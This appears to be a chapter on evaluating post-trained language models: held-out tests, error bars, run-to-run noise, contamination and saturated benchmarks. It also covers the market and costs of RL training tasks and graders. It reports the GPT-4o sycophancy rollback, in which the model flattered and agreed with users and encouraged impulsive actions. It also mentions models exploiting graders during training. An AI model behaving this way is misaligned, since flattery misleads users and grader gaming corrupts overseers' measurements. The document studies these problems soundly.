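| Unseen suite | Once, on the final candidates | Whether the gains carry over to tests that influenced no earlier choice |
| Human trials | Before release | Whether people prefer the new model, and what the tests missed |

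The Tulu 3 team tested its 8-billion-parameter model every 100 steps and chose the checkpoint with the best overall results on two benchmarks, MATH and IFEval (which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions). That was sensible, but the final scores on those two benchmarks are partly a result of choosing the checkpoint this way.

### What an unseen suite can reveal

*Tulu 3* published its split between development and unseen tests. For most skills, it paired benchmarks that the developers consulted throughout with others whose scores they didn't examine until the models were finished. They also designed the prompts for the unseen tests separately. The table shows how the smaller model's scores changed between supervised fine-tuning and the end of training:

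| Skill | Development test | Change | Unseen test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | MMLU | +2.3 | GPQA | +3.8 |
| Reasoning | BigBenchHard | −1.9 | AGIEval | +3.1 |
| Mathematics | MATH | +12.2 | DeepMind Mathematics | +3.1 |
| Coding | HumanEval | −2.3 | BigCodeBench | −4.1 |
| Following instructions | IFEval | +9.6 | IFEval-OOD | +6.7 |

Changes in score are more informative than the scores themselves. The final model got 82.4% on IFEval and only 24.3% on IFEval-OOD, which uses different kinds of instruction, but IFEval-OOD may just be harder. Most of the gain in following instructions carried over, while only a quarter of the gain in mathematics did. The developers attribute part of the shortfall in mathematics to formatting. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, and the models had learned to write LaTeX even where DeepMind Mathematics didn't need it. This disrupted their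 reasoning and the extraction of their answers. The coding result is weaker evidence, because 4.1 points on BigCodeBench is a difference of six tasks out of 148.

An experiment with the training data shows overfitting more clearly. The developers had generated about 30,000 examples from the 25 kinds of instruction in IFEval. When they left out these examples, along with similar synthetic ones for mathematics and code, the fine-tuned model's IFEval score fell by about 19 points, but its IFEval-OOD score rose slightly, from 17.6% to 18.0%. Judged by the development test alone, this data would have looked like the most valuable in the collection for following instructions.

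*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), about a later family of open models, argues that all developers should declare which tests they kept unseen. The OLMo 2 team ran the held-out tests only after release and found that most gains carried over to them. But other developers may have used the same tests during development, so comparisons between model families are less certain.

In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a newer open recipe in which many people experiment separately and a central evaluation compares the results. For pretraining decisions, they often test small models, whose scores may be near chance or differ by less than the noise. They therefore average scores across clusters of related tasks, add questions to noisy tests and drop tests that remain too noisy. In post-training, they run each stage several times with different settings. The main suite they report for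 post-training includes GPQA and AGIEval, which *Tulu 3* had kept unseen. A test is no longer unseen once a team changes a recipe because of its result, so each generation of models needs some new unseen tests.

### Error bars and paired comparisons

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from all the questions it could have contained. If a model answers a share p of n independent questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

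SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a checkpoint answers 70% of 500 questions correctly, the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 66% to 74%.

Suppose the old checkpoint answers 350 of 500 questions correctly (70.0%) and the new one 366 (73.2%). If the two had answered different sets of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(2.05² + 1.98²), or 2.85 points. The 95% interval for the gain would run from −2.4 to +8.8 points, so the new checkpoint could be worse.

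Both checkpoints answered the same questions, however, and the team can compare them one by one. Suppose their results differ on 10% of the questions:

| | Old checkpoint right | Old checkpoint wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New checkpoint right | 333 | 33 |
| New checkpoint wrong | 17 | 117 |

The 450 questions on which they agree contribute nothing to the difference. On each of the other 50, the difference is +1 or −1. If d is the share of questions with different results and δ is the difference in scores, the paired standard error is

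SE = √((d − δ²) / n)

With d = 0.1 and δ = 0.032, this comes to 1.41 points, half the unpaired figure. The interval now runs from +0.4 to +6.0 points. If the checkpoints were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 33 to 17 would occur about 3% of the time. Pairing requires only that the team save the result for each question, not just the total.

The same method gives the number of questions a team needs. To detect a true difference δ 80% of the time, with a 5% risk of seeing one that isn't there, it needs about

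n = 7.85 × d / δ²

If two checkpoints' results differ on 10% of questions, detecting a 3-point gain takes about 870 questions and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 7,850. Miller's example, which assumes continuous scores without sampling noise, gives 969 questions for a 3-point gain. That figure mistakenly uses 1/9 for the variance of the difference. The correct value is 1/12, which reduces the requirement to about 727 questions.

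These formulas assume that questions are independent. Many reading tests ask several questions about each passage, and a multilingual test may translate one question into ten languages. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. On DROP, a reading test, Miller found that accounting for this raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. A team with such a test should calculate the standard error from groups of related questions, not individual ones.

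Picking the top scorer from many checkpoints also tends to overstate how good it is. Suppose a team tests 20 equally good checkpoints on the same 500 questions, and for any two checkpoints, one is right and the other wrong on 10% of the questions. The top scorer will be about 1.9 percentage points above the average by luck. This is one reason to confirm the winner on questions that weren't used to choose it.

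### Noise from sampling and training

Even with the same questions, a model can score differently each time, because it samples its answers at random. Lambert's 2026 lecture on evaluation gives standard deviations from the OLMo 3 project, which ran each test three times on 14 models with a fixed setup:

| Test | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|
| GPQA | 1.48 |
| AlpacaEval 3 | 1.24 |
| IFEval | 0.88 |
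| ZebraLogic | 0.56 |
| AIME 2024, average of 32 runs | 0.54 |
| LiveCodeBench, average of 10 runs | 0.29 |
| MATH | 0.25 |

Lambert puts the variation between runs at 0.25 to 1.5 points for most current tests and suspects that it is larger for tests of agents. On GPQA, two single runs of the same model would typically differ by about 2 points. As a rule, he treats a one-point gap between two companies' announced scores as noise.

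Averaging several answers to each question reduces this variation, but not the uncertainty from having a limited number of questions. If difficulty is spread evenly, Miller calculates that using two answers per question instead of one lowers the total variance by a third, and using four lowers it by half. No number of answers can lower it by more than two-thirds. On these assumptions, using ten answers instead of one on a test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, would reduce the smallest difference a team can reliably detect from about 13 points to about 7. Similar checkpoints agree more often than the models in this example, so a team comparing them can detect smaller differences.

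Training results also depend on the random seed, which determines such things as the order of the data. *Tulu 3* reports average scores of 70.0, 71.8 and 72.6 for three fine-tuning runs of its 70-billion-parameter model that differed only in the seed. The average scores for five runs of the smaller model ranged from 59.8 to 60.1. In *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), the standard deviation across three runs of a small Gemma model was at most 1.2 points on any test.

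A team choosing between two finished checkpoints can ignore the random seed, since it will release one particular model. If it wants to know which data or algorithm to use next time, it needs more than one run of each. When scores vary between seeds as much as they did for Tulu 3's larger model, a team could adopt a useless change because its run happened to have a good seed.

### Prompts, token limits and sampling settings

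A change in the test setup can move scores more than a change in the model. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) warns that a higher score may only mean that the measurement has changed. The Tulu 3 developers tried two prompts for DeepMind Mathematics, one that gave worked examples and one that explained the task and the answer format.

| Model | Prompt with worked examples | Prompt with instructions |
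|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 21.2% | 54.7% |
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 2 8B | 21.7% | 13.6% |

The two models looked equal with the first prompt, but Qwen was 41 points ahead with the second. On MATH, trying three ways of extracting the final answer instead of one also raised some scores by up to 10 points. A team should settle the prompt and the extraction rules before it compares checkpoints, then read some of the answers marked wrong for each checkpoint.

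Token limits can penalise a model for reasoning at length. Suppose the old checkpoint gets 72% of questions right when it finishes, and the limit cuts off 2% of its answers. The new one gets 80% right when it finishes, but the limit cuts off 15%. If the cut-off questions are no easier or harder than the rest, the old checkpoint scores 70.6% and the new one 68.0%, even though the new one reasons better. With a generous limit, a worse reasoner can score higher by reasoning for longer, since longer reasoning usually raises scores and few announcements compare models at equal length. The team should test with the limit it plans for real users and report accuracy together with the average length and the share of answers cut off.

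The sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are, should match real use. Miller advises against lowering it to get repeatable scores. In one of his examples with true-or-false questions, a model at temperature zero always gets a question right if its probability of a right answer would otherwise be above one half, and always gets it wrong if that probability would be below. The scores no longer vary between runs, but the smallest achievable variance across questions triples. Lambert notes that reasoning models generally need a temperature above zero to perform best.

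The number of attempts matters as well. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If c of n sampled attempts are right, the standard estimate for one problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With 4 right out of 20, pass@1 is 20% and pass@10 is 96%. A team whose users see only one answer should compare checkpoints on pass@1, because a higher temperature can improve pass@100 while making single answers worse.

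The software around the model can change scores too. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that even the batch size and the way a model is split across chips have an effect. The most extreme case it cites comes from a test made of small games, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on one game without a harness and 97.1% with a hand-written one. The only safe way to compare checkpoints is therefore to rerun the old one alongside the new one with identical settings, rather than use its score from an old report.

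### Test questions in the training data

Benchmark questions are often public, so they can enter training data by accident, through web pages that reproduce them or older datasets that already contain them. *Tulu 3* lists several public datasets that overlapped with its tests. The developers removed 11.3% of NuminaMath-TIR for overlap with MATH, and 5.4% of a collection of real ChatGPT conversations for overlap with safety tests. Users may have caused the second overlap by pasting well-known jailbreak prompts into ChatGPT.

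To find such overlaps, the developers looked for runs of eight consecutive tokens that appeared in both a test question and a training prompt. They flagged a question if these runs covered more than half of its tokens, and flagged a training set if it overlapped with more than 2% of any test's questions. They removed every set that overlapped with the unseen tests. If a set overlapped only with development tests and the model needed it, they removed just the matching examples. Scores fell slightly after these rounds of cleaning, possibly because the model lost useful data or an unfair advantage.

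The method catches problems copied with different numbers but misses thorough rewordings and translations. The developers also tried embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. But embeddings couldn't reliably distinguish a reworded test question from an ordinary question on the same subject. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) uses embeddings to search for reworded test questions in a 1% sample of OLMo 3's pretraining data and in all the data for its Instruct model. Outsiders can do this only because the OLMo team published its data.

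For models with secret training data, the evidence of contamination is indirect. Lambert argues that only contamination can explain why random rewards improved Qwen models' benchmark scores. That may be too strong, since Zhu and Kang found that rewarding a model merely for boxing its answer also improved its first attempts. A better test is to change the numbers in each problem and see whether the score drops. Ettinger and colleagues removed overlaps between their reinforcement learning questions and the earlier training data, so that researchers can study RLVR without suspecting contamination.

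A team can test its own checkpoints on private questions that it has never published or sent to an outside service. If both checkpoints come from the same pretrained model, contamination in pretraining may affect them about equally, but test questions that leak into the new post-training data will favour only the new checkpoint.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The updated model also validated doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 2025) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

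The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. One new reward signal came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial individually. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback sometimes favours more agreeable answers.

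Before release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and in a small trial comparing the two versions, users seemed to like the new one. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy as such. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It had to choose between the favourable numbers and the testers' impressions, and it launched the model.

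The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision.

The user trial was weaker evidence than it appeared, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. Training had pushed the model towards answers that win immediate approval, so it was likely to do well in a trial of users' immediate reactions. Adding more users would have made the result more precise, but wouldn't have shown whether the advice was good for them. The testers' doubts were vague, but they were based on a different kind of evidence.

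OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models before release. Other teams can write down before a trial which findings would stop a release. A tester's concern is harder to dismiss after good results arrive if someone is already assigned to investigate it.

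### How quickly tests wear out

A test can separate checkpoints only while some pass questions that others fail. FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, lost this ability in just over a year. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In June 2026, Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* introduced a corrected set of 43 problems, part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected set. Astra then solved the last problem no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

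The two scores come from different versions, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain. But the errors can't explain most of it. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been faulty, a perfect model could still have solved the other 58%. The set was also too small for choosing between similar checkpoints, because with 43 problems the standard error of a score near 50% is almost 8 points.

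Wrong answer keys can hide saturation. Lambert observes that most tests level off at 90–95% because the key is wrong on the remaining questions. His example is a question about the rarest noble gas on Earth from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert problems. The official answer is oganesson, a synthetic element that probably isn't a gas. Near such a ceiling, a higher score may only mean that a model reproduces the key's mistakes. OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks raised the same concern.

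METR's tests also have too few long tasks to measure the newest models reliably. For each model, METR estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The estimate was 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. If a suite had ten tasks of that length and a model completed five, its true success rate could be from about 20% to 80%. In June, METR described its figures for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

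A team should therefore start building a replacement test while scores on the old one can still rise. It can run both tests on the same few checkpoints to see whether the rankings match. If they don't, someone should read the answers that caused the difference before the team relies on the new test to choose a model.

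## What graders cost and who builds them

A training task from an outside supplier usually costs $200 to $2,000, which may be less than the compute a laboratory spends on training with it. As output grows, suppliers find it easier to recruit task writers than to check their work. Whether checking limits progress depends on how much of it models can take over and whether training on checkable tasks also improves work that no program can check.

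### Who does the work

Suppose a laboratory learns that its model often files expense reports under the wrong category. Five groups of people help turn this into training:

1. Researchers read failed attempts, find the weakness and decide what the new tasks should cover and how hard they should be.
2. Accountants write the tasks, the expected results and the conditions a correct report must meet.
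3. Software engineers build the copy of the expense program and the test harness.
4. Reviewers attempt the tasks without seeing the answers and look for ways to pass without doing the work.
5. A grader team measures error rates, watches for exploits during training and decides when to change a grader.

Outside suppliers often do the second, third and fourth jobs. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) describes software engineers building environments while contractors from each profession design the tasks, write solutions and specify what earns a reward. The contracts typically last at least three months. The laboratory has to do the fifth job itself, because suppliers don't always know how their customers use the tasks (Barber and Denain). A supplier that never sees the rollouts can't tell whether a model has learned to exploit its grader.

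Large projects divide the writing further. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más "escuchado" por Milei* describes the work of Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida who also works for Mercor, a company that hires professionals to train AI systems. Her team of 40 contractors invents cases and uses them to write instructions for a model. In one case, the model has to write a pupil's developmental history from two interviews, school records and a medical report. A second team reviews the model's answers, and a third adds further information. Kozak thinks hundreds of people work on the project. She earns as much from 20 hours of this work as from 40 hours at her school job.

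One founder told Barber and Denain that writing good tasks depends more on knowing the field and being skilled at prompting than on knowing machine learning. A researcher thought a very heavy user of coding agents might know better than an AI researcher what current models can't do. Supervisors are harder to find. They have to keep contractors motivated and stop them from handing in work that a language model wrote. Paying only for accepted tasks doesn't help with this unless the reviewers can recognise a bad one.

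### In-house teams, vendors and software companies

The table compares the three main ways to get tasks. The entries on quality control are mostly inferences from what each party can see.

| | Speed | Secrecy | Expertise | Quality control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Slow to expand | Strongest | Good for AI research and coding | Can read training rollouts and repair graders during a run |
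| Data vendor | Fast, with experts already on its books | Weak, even with an exclusive contract | Covers many professions | Has its own reviewers, but may never see the rollouts |
| Software company | Depends on the partnership | The partner learns what the laboratory is working on | Knows its own product best | Can compare the copy with the real product |

Laboratories have already changed suppliers to protect their secrets. Scale AI was one of their largest data suppliers until Meta invested in it in 2025. According to Kourabi and Patel, several laboratories then mostly stopped using Scale to keep Meta from seeing what data they wanted most. A vendor can also leak data by accident. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article from the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), reports that Mercor leaked four terabytes of data and that Meta suspended its work with the company.

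Laboratories combine the three sources differently. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and, in most domains, requires them to use specified sandbox software. This should make it easier to run and check what they deliver. OpenAI buys from fewer vendors but spends more in total, and is building an in-house team to avoid paying vendors' margins. Google already owns the spreadsheet, email and document programs that others have to copy, and can see how people use them. Other laboratories have partnered with software companies, as Anthropic has with Benchling, which makes software for biologists. Barber and Denain think these partners probably help build tasks, but don't know the terms.

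A laboratory could reasonably write the first few dozen tasks of a new kind itself. Its researchers would learn what a good task looks like, and a vendor could then produce more to that standard. Having a vendor write all the tasks from the start saves time, but leaves the laboratory with no standard of its own for judging them.

### Prices

Barber and Denain published these prices in early 2026. The price for a simple replica comes from SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel's firm, and the price for a complex replica comes from a single interviewee.

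| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Most tasks | $200–2,000 |
| An especially complex software task | Up to about $20,000, but rarely |
| Replica of a simple website | About $20,000 |
| Replica of a complex product, such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

Contracts are often worth six or seven figures per quarter. A $20,000 replica of a simple website adds $100 to the cost of each task if 200 tasks share it, and a $300,000 replica of a complex product adds $1,500. The replica can therefore cost more than the tasks that run in it. Laboratories reuse replicas for later models. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of replicas of simple websites. At $20,000 each, 300 would cost $6 million.

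If an expert costs $100 an hour, a price of $200 to $2,000 per task covers 2 to 20 hours of work, and less after the vendor's margin. The maintainers who wrote FrontierCode, Cognition's coding benchmark, spent over 40 hours on each task. Most tasks on the market therefore probably get much less checking than those in the most careful benchmarks.

Exclusive rights are expensive because the vendor gives up other sales. A vendor that could sell the same task to four or five laboratories would have to charge a single buyer four or five times the price to earn as much. Tasks also lose value as models improve, so vendors want to sell to many customers quickly, as the newsletter ChinaTalk points out. Exclusivity doesn't make a task better. According to ChinaTalk, Chinese laboratories reportedly buy the same environments as Anthropic and OpenAI because they know these work. An exclusive contract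 also covers only the product, so the vendor's staff can still avoid designs that failed when they build for the next customer.

### The compute spent on each task

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, estimate what it costs to train on a task:

500,000 tokens × $15 per million tokens × 64 rollouts × 5 uses = $2,400

One rollout costs $7.50, so a group of 64 costs $480, and using the task in five research or production runs costs $2,400. The authors conclude that a laboratory shouldn't economise on tasks, because saving a few hundred dollars on a poor task wastes much more than that in training. In August 2025, they predicted that laboratories would spend a few thousand dollars per task within about a year. In early 2026, most tasks still cost less than that.

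The estimate is uncertain, and it comes from the founders of Mechanize, which sells environments. They projected that rollouts, then about 100,000 tokens long, would grow fivefold in a year. Without that growth, the total is $480. The $15 is what customers paid to use the model Grok 4. That price is right if the laboratory could otherwise have sold the same computing time, but too high if it had spare capacity. In a comment on the AI Alignment Forum, jsd quotes a lower estimate of $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task, based on 100 to 1,000 rollouts at 10 cents to a dollar each.

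### When a cheaper task costs more

A faulty task uses as much compute as a sound one, so a team should compare suppliers by their total cost per sound task:

cost per sound task = (price + compute) / (1 − share of faulty tasks)

Suppose supplier A charges $500 per task and 40% of its tasks are faulty, while supplier B charges $1,500 and 10% are faulty.

| Cost per sound task | Supplier A | Supplier B |
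|---|---|---|
| Price alone | $833 | $1,667 |
| With $480 of compute per task | $1,633 | $2,200 |
| With $2,400 of compute per task | $4,833 | $4,333 |

Supplier A is cheaper than B only when compute costs less than $1,500 per task. A rate of 40% isn't extreme, since Zhang and colleagues found unfair tests in 55% of the SWE-Gym tasks they judged. The formula also treats a faulty task as merely wasted, although training on wrong labels can make a model less accurate.

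The comparison changes if the team checks tasks before training. Dan and colleagues spent about an hour of engineering time on each SWE-Bench Pro task they repaired and kept, so suppose a check costs $200. If it finds every fault, the team can discard the faulty tasks before spending compute on them. At $2,400 of compute per task, a sound task then costs $3,567 from A and $4,289 from B. If the check finds only half of the faults, a sound task from A costs $4,367, slightly more than one from B without any check. Buying the cheaper tasks therefore makes sense for a team that can reliably recognise the bad ones.

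### The market in late 2026

Sales have grown quickly. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reports that Micro1, which supplies training data and expert feedback, raised its gross annual revenue from $100 million to $500 million in eight months. Handshake had passed $1 billion earlier in the year, and Mercor reached $2 billion in the summer. Gross revenue includes what the companies pay the experts. CzechCrunch's *Jsou tři, je jim teprve 22 a na papíře mají miliardy* relays Mercor's claim that over 30,000 contractors together earned more than $1.5 million a day in October 2025. That averages about $50 a day each, so most of them probably worked only a few hours a week.

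In November 2026, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its value a year earlier, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). A valuation reflects what investors expect and is weak evidence of whether the tasks improve models. Vendors' own statements need similar caution. Bespoke Labs, which sells training environments and raised $40 million in July, is betting that better environments matter more than bigger models, Dina (2026) reports in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*.

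Some vendors now buy companies' internal records to build environments for models. Micro1 says it will spend $1 billion on such records within a year, and it pays $100,000 to $2 million for a medium-sized company's data, according to Inc. Russia. It can freeze a company's messages and documents at a certain date and sell them as an environment in which a model continues the work. This could avoid some of the faults of invented workplaces, but the company's employees are unlikely to have a say in the sale or get a share of the money.

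虎嗅网 reports that Chinese suppliers quote 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for one record of a user's behaviour and about 10,000 yuan for a complete record of a piece of work. It also reports that model developers have begun to calculate the return on these purchases, compare training runs with and without a supplier's data, and blacklist suppliers whose data turns out to be poor. Comparing runs is the most direct test of a supplier, but each comparison requires its own training run, and detecting a small effect may take several.

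No separate figure is available for international sales of environments. ChinaTalk puts American data companies' sales to Chinese laboratories at roughly half a billion dollars and names Mercor and Surge AI among the sellers. That estimate comes from Forbes and covers data services of all kinds, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

### Building tasks automatically

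A shortage of people may not matter for long if models can build and check tasks by themselves. Automation has gone furthest in coding, because a program can run each candidate task. Kourabi and Patel describe two methods.

SWE-rebench builds its tasks from real fixes. Its pipeline took about 450,000 pull requests from 30,000 repositories and kept those that had resolved an issue, changed the tests and described the problem well enough. A language model then read each project's files and wrote instructions for installing it. Finally, the pipeline ran the tests before and after each fix and kept a task only if at least one test failed before the fix, all the failing tests passed afterwards and no other test broke. This left 21,336 tasks, about 5% of the pull requests.

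SWE-smith creates new bugs instead. A language model installs the latest version of a project, and the pipeline damages working code in one of four ways:

- a model rewrites a function with a subtle error
- a program makes a mechanical change, such as swapping the two branches of a condition
- a model reverses an old fix in the current code
- the pipeline combines several small bugs into a harder one

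It keeps a bug if the bug makes at least one existing test fail. This method can produce tasks from any part of a project, but real fixes give more realistic bugs. Kourabi and Patel expect that the large laboratories use both methods. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks taken from GitHub.

These pipelines automate finding the code, installing it and running the reference solution. This has made coding tasks plentiful, but it hasn't settled which of them are sound. The checks Kourabi and Patel describe don't try a different correct fix, so they can't detect a test that rejects one. SWE-rebench's conditions would admit most of the faulty SWE-Gym tasks, because an unfair test also fails before the official fix and passes after it.

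Models are also taking over some of the checking. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro used agents to investigate suspect tasks, but a researcher made the final decision. The Qwen team's reviewing agent was accurate enough to sort a large collection, but not to replace other checks. PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026) reports Mercor's claim that it spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries. That suggests heavy automation, but the comparison may leave out pay for Mercor's thousands of experts, who are contractors.

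Supporters of the bottleneck claim can reply that models share blind spots with the models they check. If the same misunderstanding leads one model to write an unfair test and another to approve it, more automatic review won't help. Opponents can answer that people miss faults too. Three experts reviewed each candidate task for SWE-bench Verified, and many unfair tests still got through. A team can measure whether people or models miss more by planting known faults in a few hundred tasks and having both review them.

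### Can a small expense be the limiting one?

Laboratories spend far more on compute than on tasks. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use. Half of the annual environment budget Anthropic had discussed would be about 8% of that amount. The comparison is rough because the $1 billion was a plan, not a recorded expense.

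Tasks can still be the bottleneck despite this gap. Suppose a laboratory has $24 million for compute, enough for 10,000 tasks at $2,400 each, but has only 5,000 sound tasks, which cost $1,000 each. Tasks are then 17% of its spending, but doubling the compute budget would mostly pay for more attempts at the same 5,000 tasks. Spending another $5 million on sound tasks would let the laboratory use its existing compute on 5,000 new ones.

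The bottleneck claim requires that money can't quickly buy more tasks of the same quality, since otherwise the laboratory could simply buy the other 5,000. Several people in the business say money can't. One founder told Barber and Denain that only the difficulty of producing more tasks at the required quality kept the company's revenue from growing. Greenbot's *Silicon Valley turns to virtual environments to teach AI* reports that Ross Taylor, a former research lead at Meta, said in 2025 that even the best public environments usually needed serious modification before they worked. Micro1's fivefold growth suggests that supply can expand fast, but revenue doesn't measure quality, and the blacklisting of suppliers suggests that quality hasn't always kept up.

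Another argument is that compute is the real limit. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* compares how much a model can learn per token in pretraining and in RLVR. The model learns from every token in pretraining, but in RLVR it may write thousands or millions of tokens before it gets one verdict. A right-or-wrong verdict carries at most one bit of information, and only about 0.19 bits if the model passes 3% of the time. Even a perfect verifier can't raise that limit, so learning more takes more rollouts.

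But by the same calculation, grading errors are more expensive, because each wrong verdict spoils an expensive rollout. Better graders can also give more feedback on each rollout, for example by scoring individual steps, as some systems do with Lean proofs. Compute and good tasks are complements, as Erdil and colleagues argue, so each becomes more valuable as a laboratory gets more of the other. Which one limits progress can differ between laboratories, and between mathematics and office work at the same laboratory.

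The claim also needs to be testable. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, a 2025 post by a writer who had come to doubt that rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning would speed up AI progress, describes a common response that earlier increases used poor environments and good ones will bring a jump. People could use that response to excuse any disappointing result. A fairer test holds compute constant and changes only the quality of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues came close to this when they compared audited and original coding tasks. The audited set had an advantage of less than 3 points, which supports the view that quality matters but is much smaller than a jump.

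### Does training on checkable work transfer?

The bottleneck would matter much less if a model trained on mathematics and code also got better at tasks such as advising patients. A laboratory could then rely on tasks cheap to grade and skip most of the expensive ones.

People who sell tasks doubt that transfer goes that far. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, reports that Chetan Rane of Scale AI sees evidence of some generalisation but also "fundamental limitations". Neither seller gives numbers, and both have a commercial interest in poor transfer, because it means customers need new tasks for every kind of work.

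OpenAI's models, by contrast, may show that training on mathematics and code also improves performance on other work, but nobody outside the company can separate that effect from those of the website replicas and expert data it was also buying. Kourabi and Patel say that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used the same pretrained model, so post-training produced 18 months of gains. GPT-5.2 won or tied about 71% of GDPval's comparisons with professionals, on work that can't be graded against an answer key. This would be strong evidence of transfer if its training had rewarded only mathematics and code.

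*Tulu 3* does measure transfer to unseen tests, but only between checkable tests. Most of the smaller model's gain in following instructions carried over to the unseen test, but only a quarter of its gain in mathematics did, so transfer was partial even within a skill. The training also included preference optimisation, so the gains don't come from verifiers alone.

Bad habits can also transfer, as they did in Anthropic's experiment with exploitable environments. If the effects of training on checkable tasks do spread to other work, grader quality matters more, because errors in a grader may affect far more than the tasks it grades.

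A direct test would train a copy of a checkpoint on checkable tasks only, then have experts compare the two models' answers to open-ended requests without knowing which model wrote which. If the copy's true win rate is 55%, the test would need about 785 comparisons, ignoring ties, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. On GDPval, each comparison took experts over an hour. At one hour per comparison and $100 an hour, the test would cost about $79,000, roughly what Erdil and colleagues expect a laboratory to spend on compute for 33 tasks.
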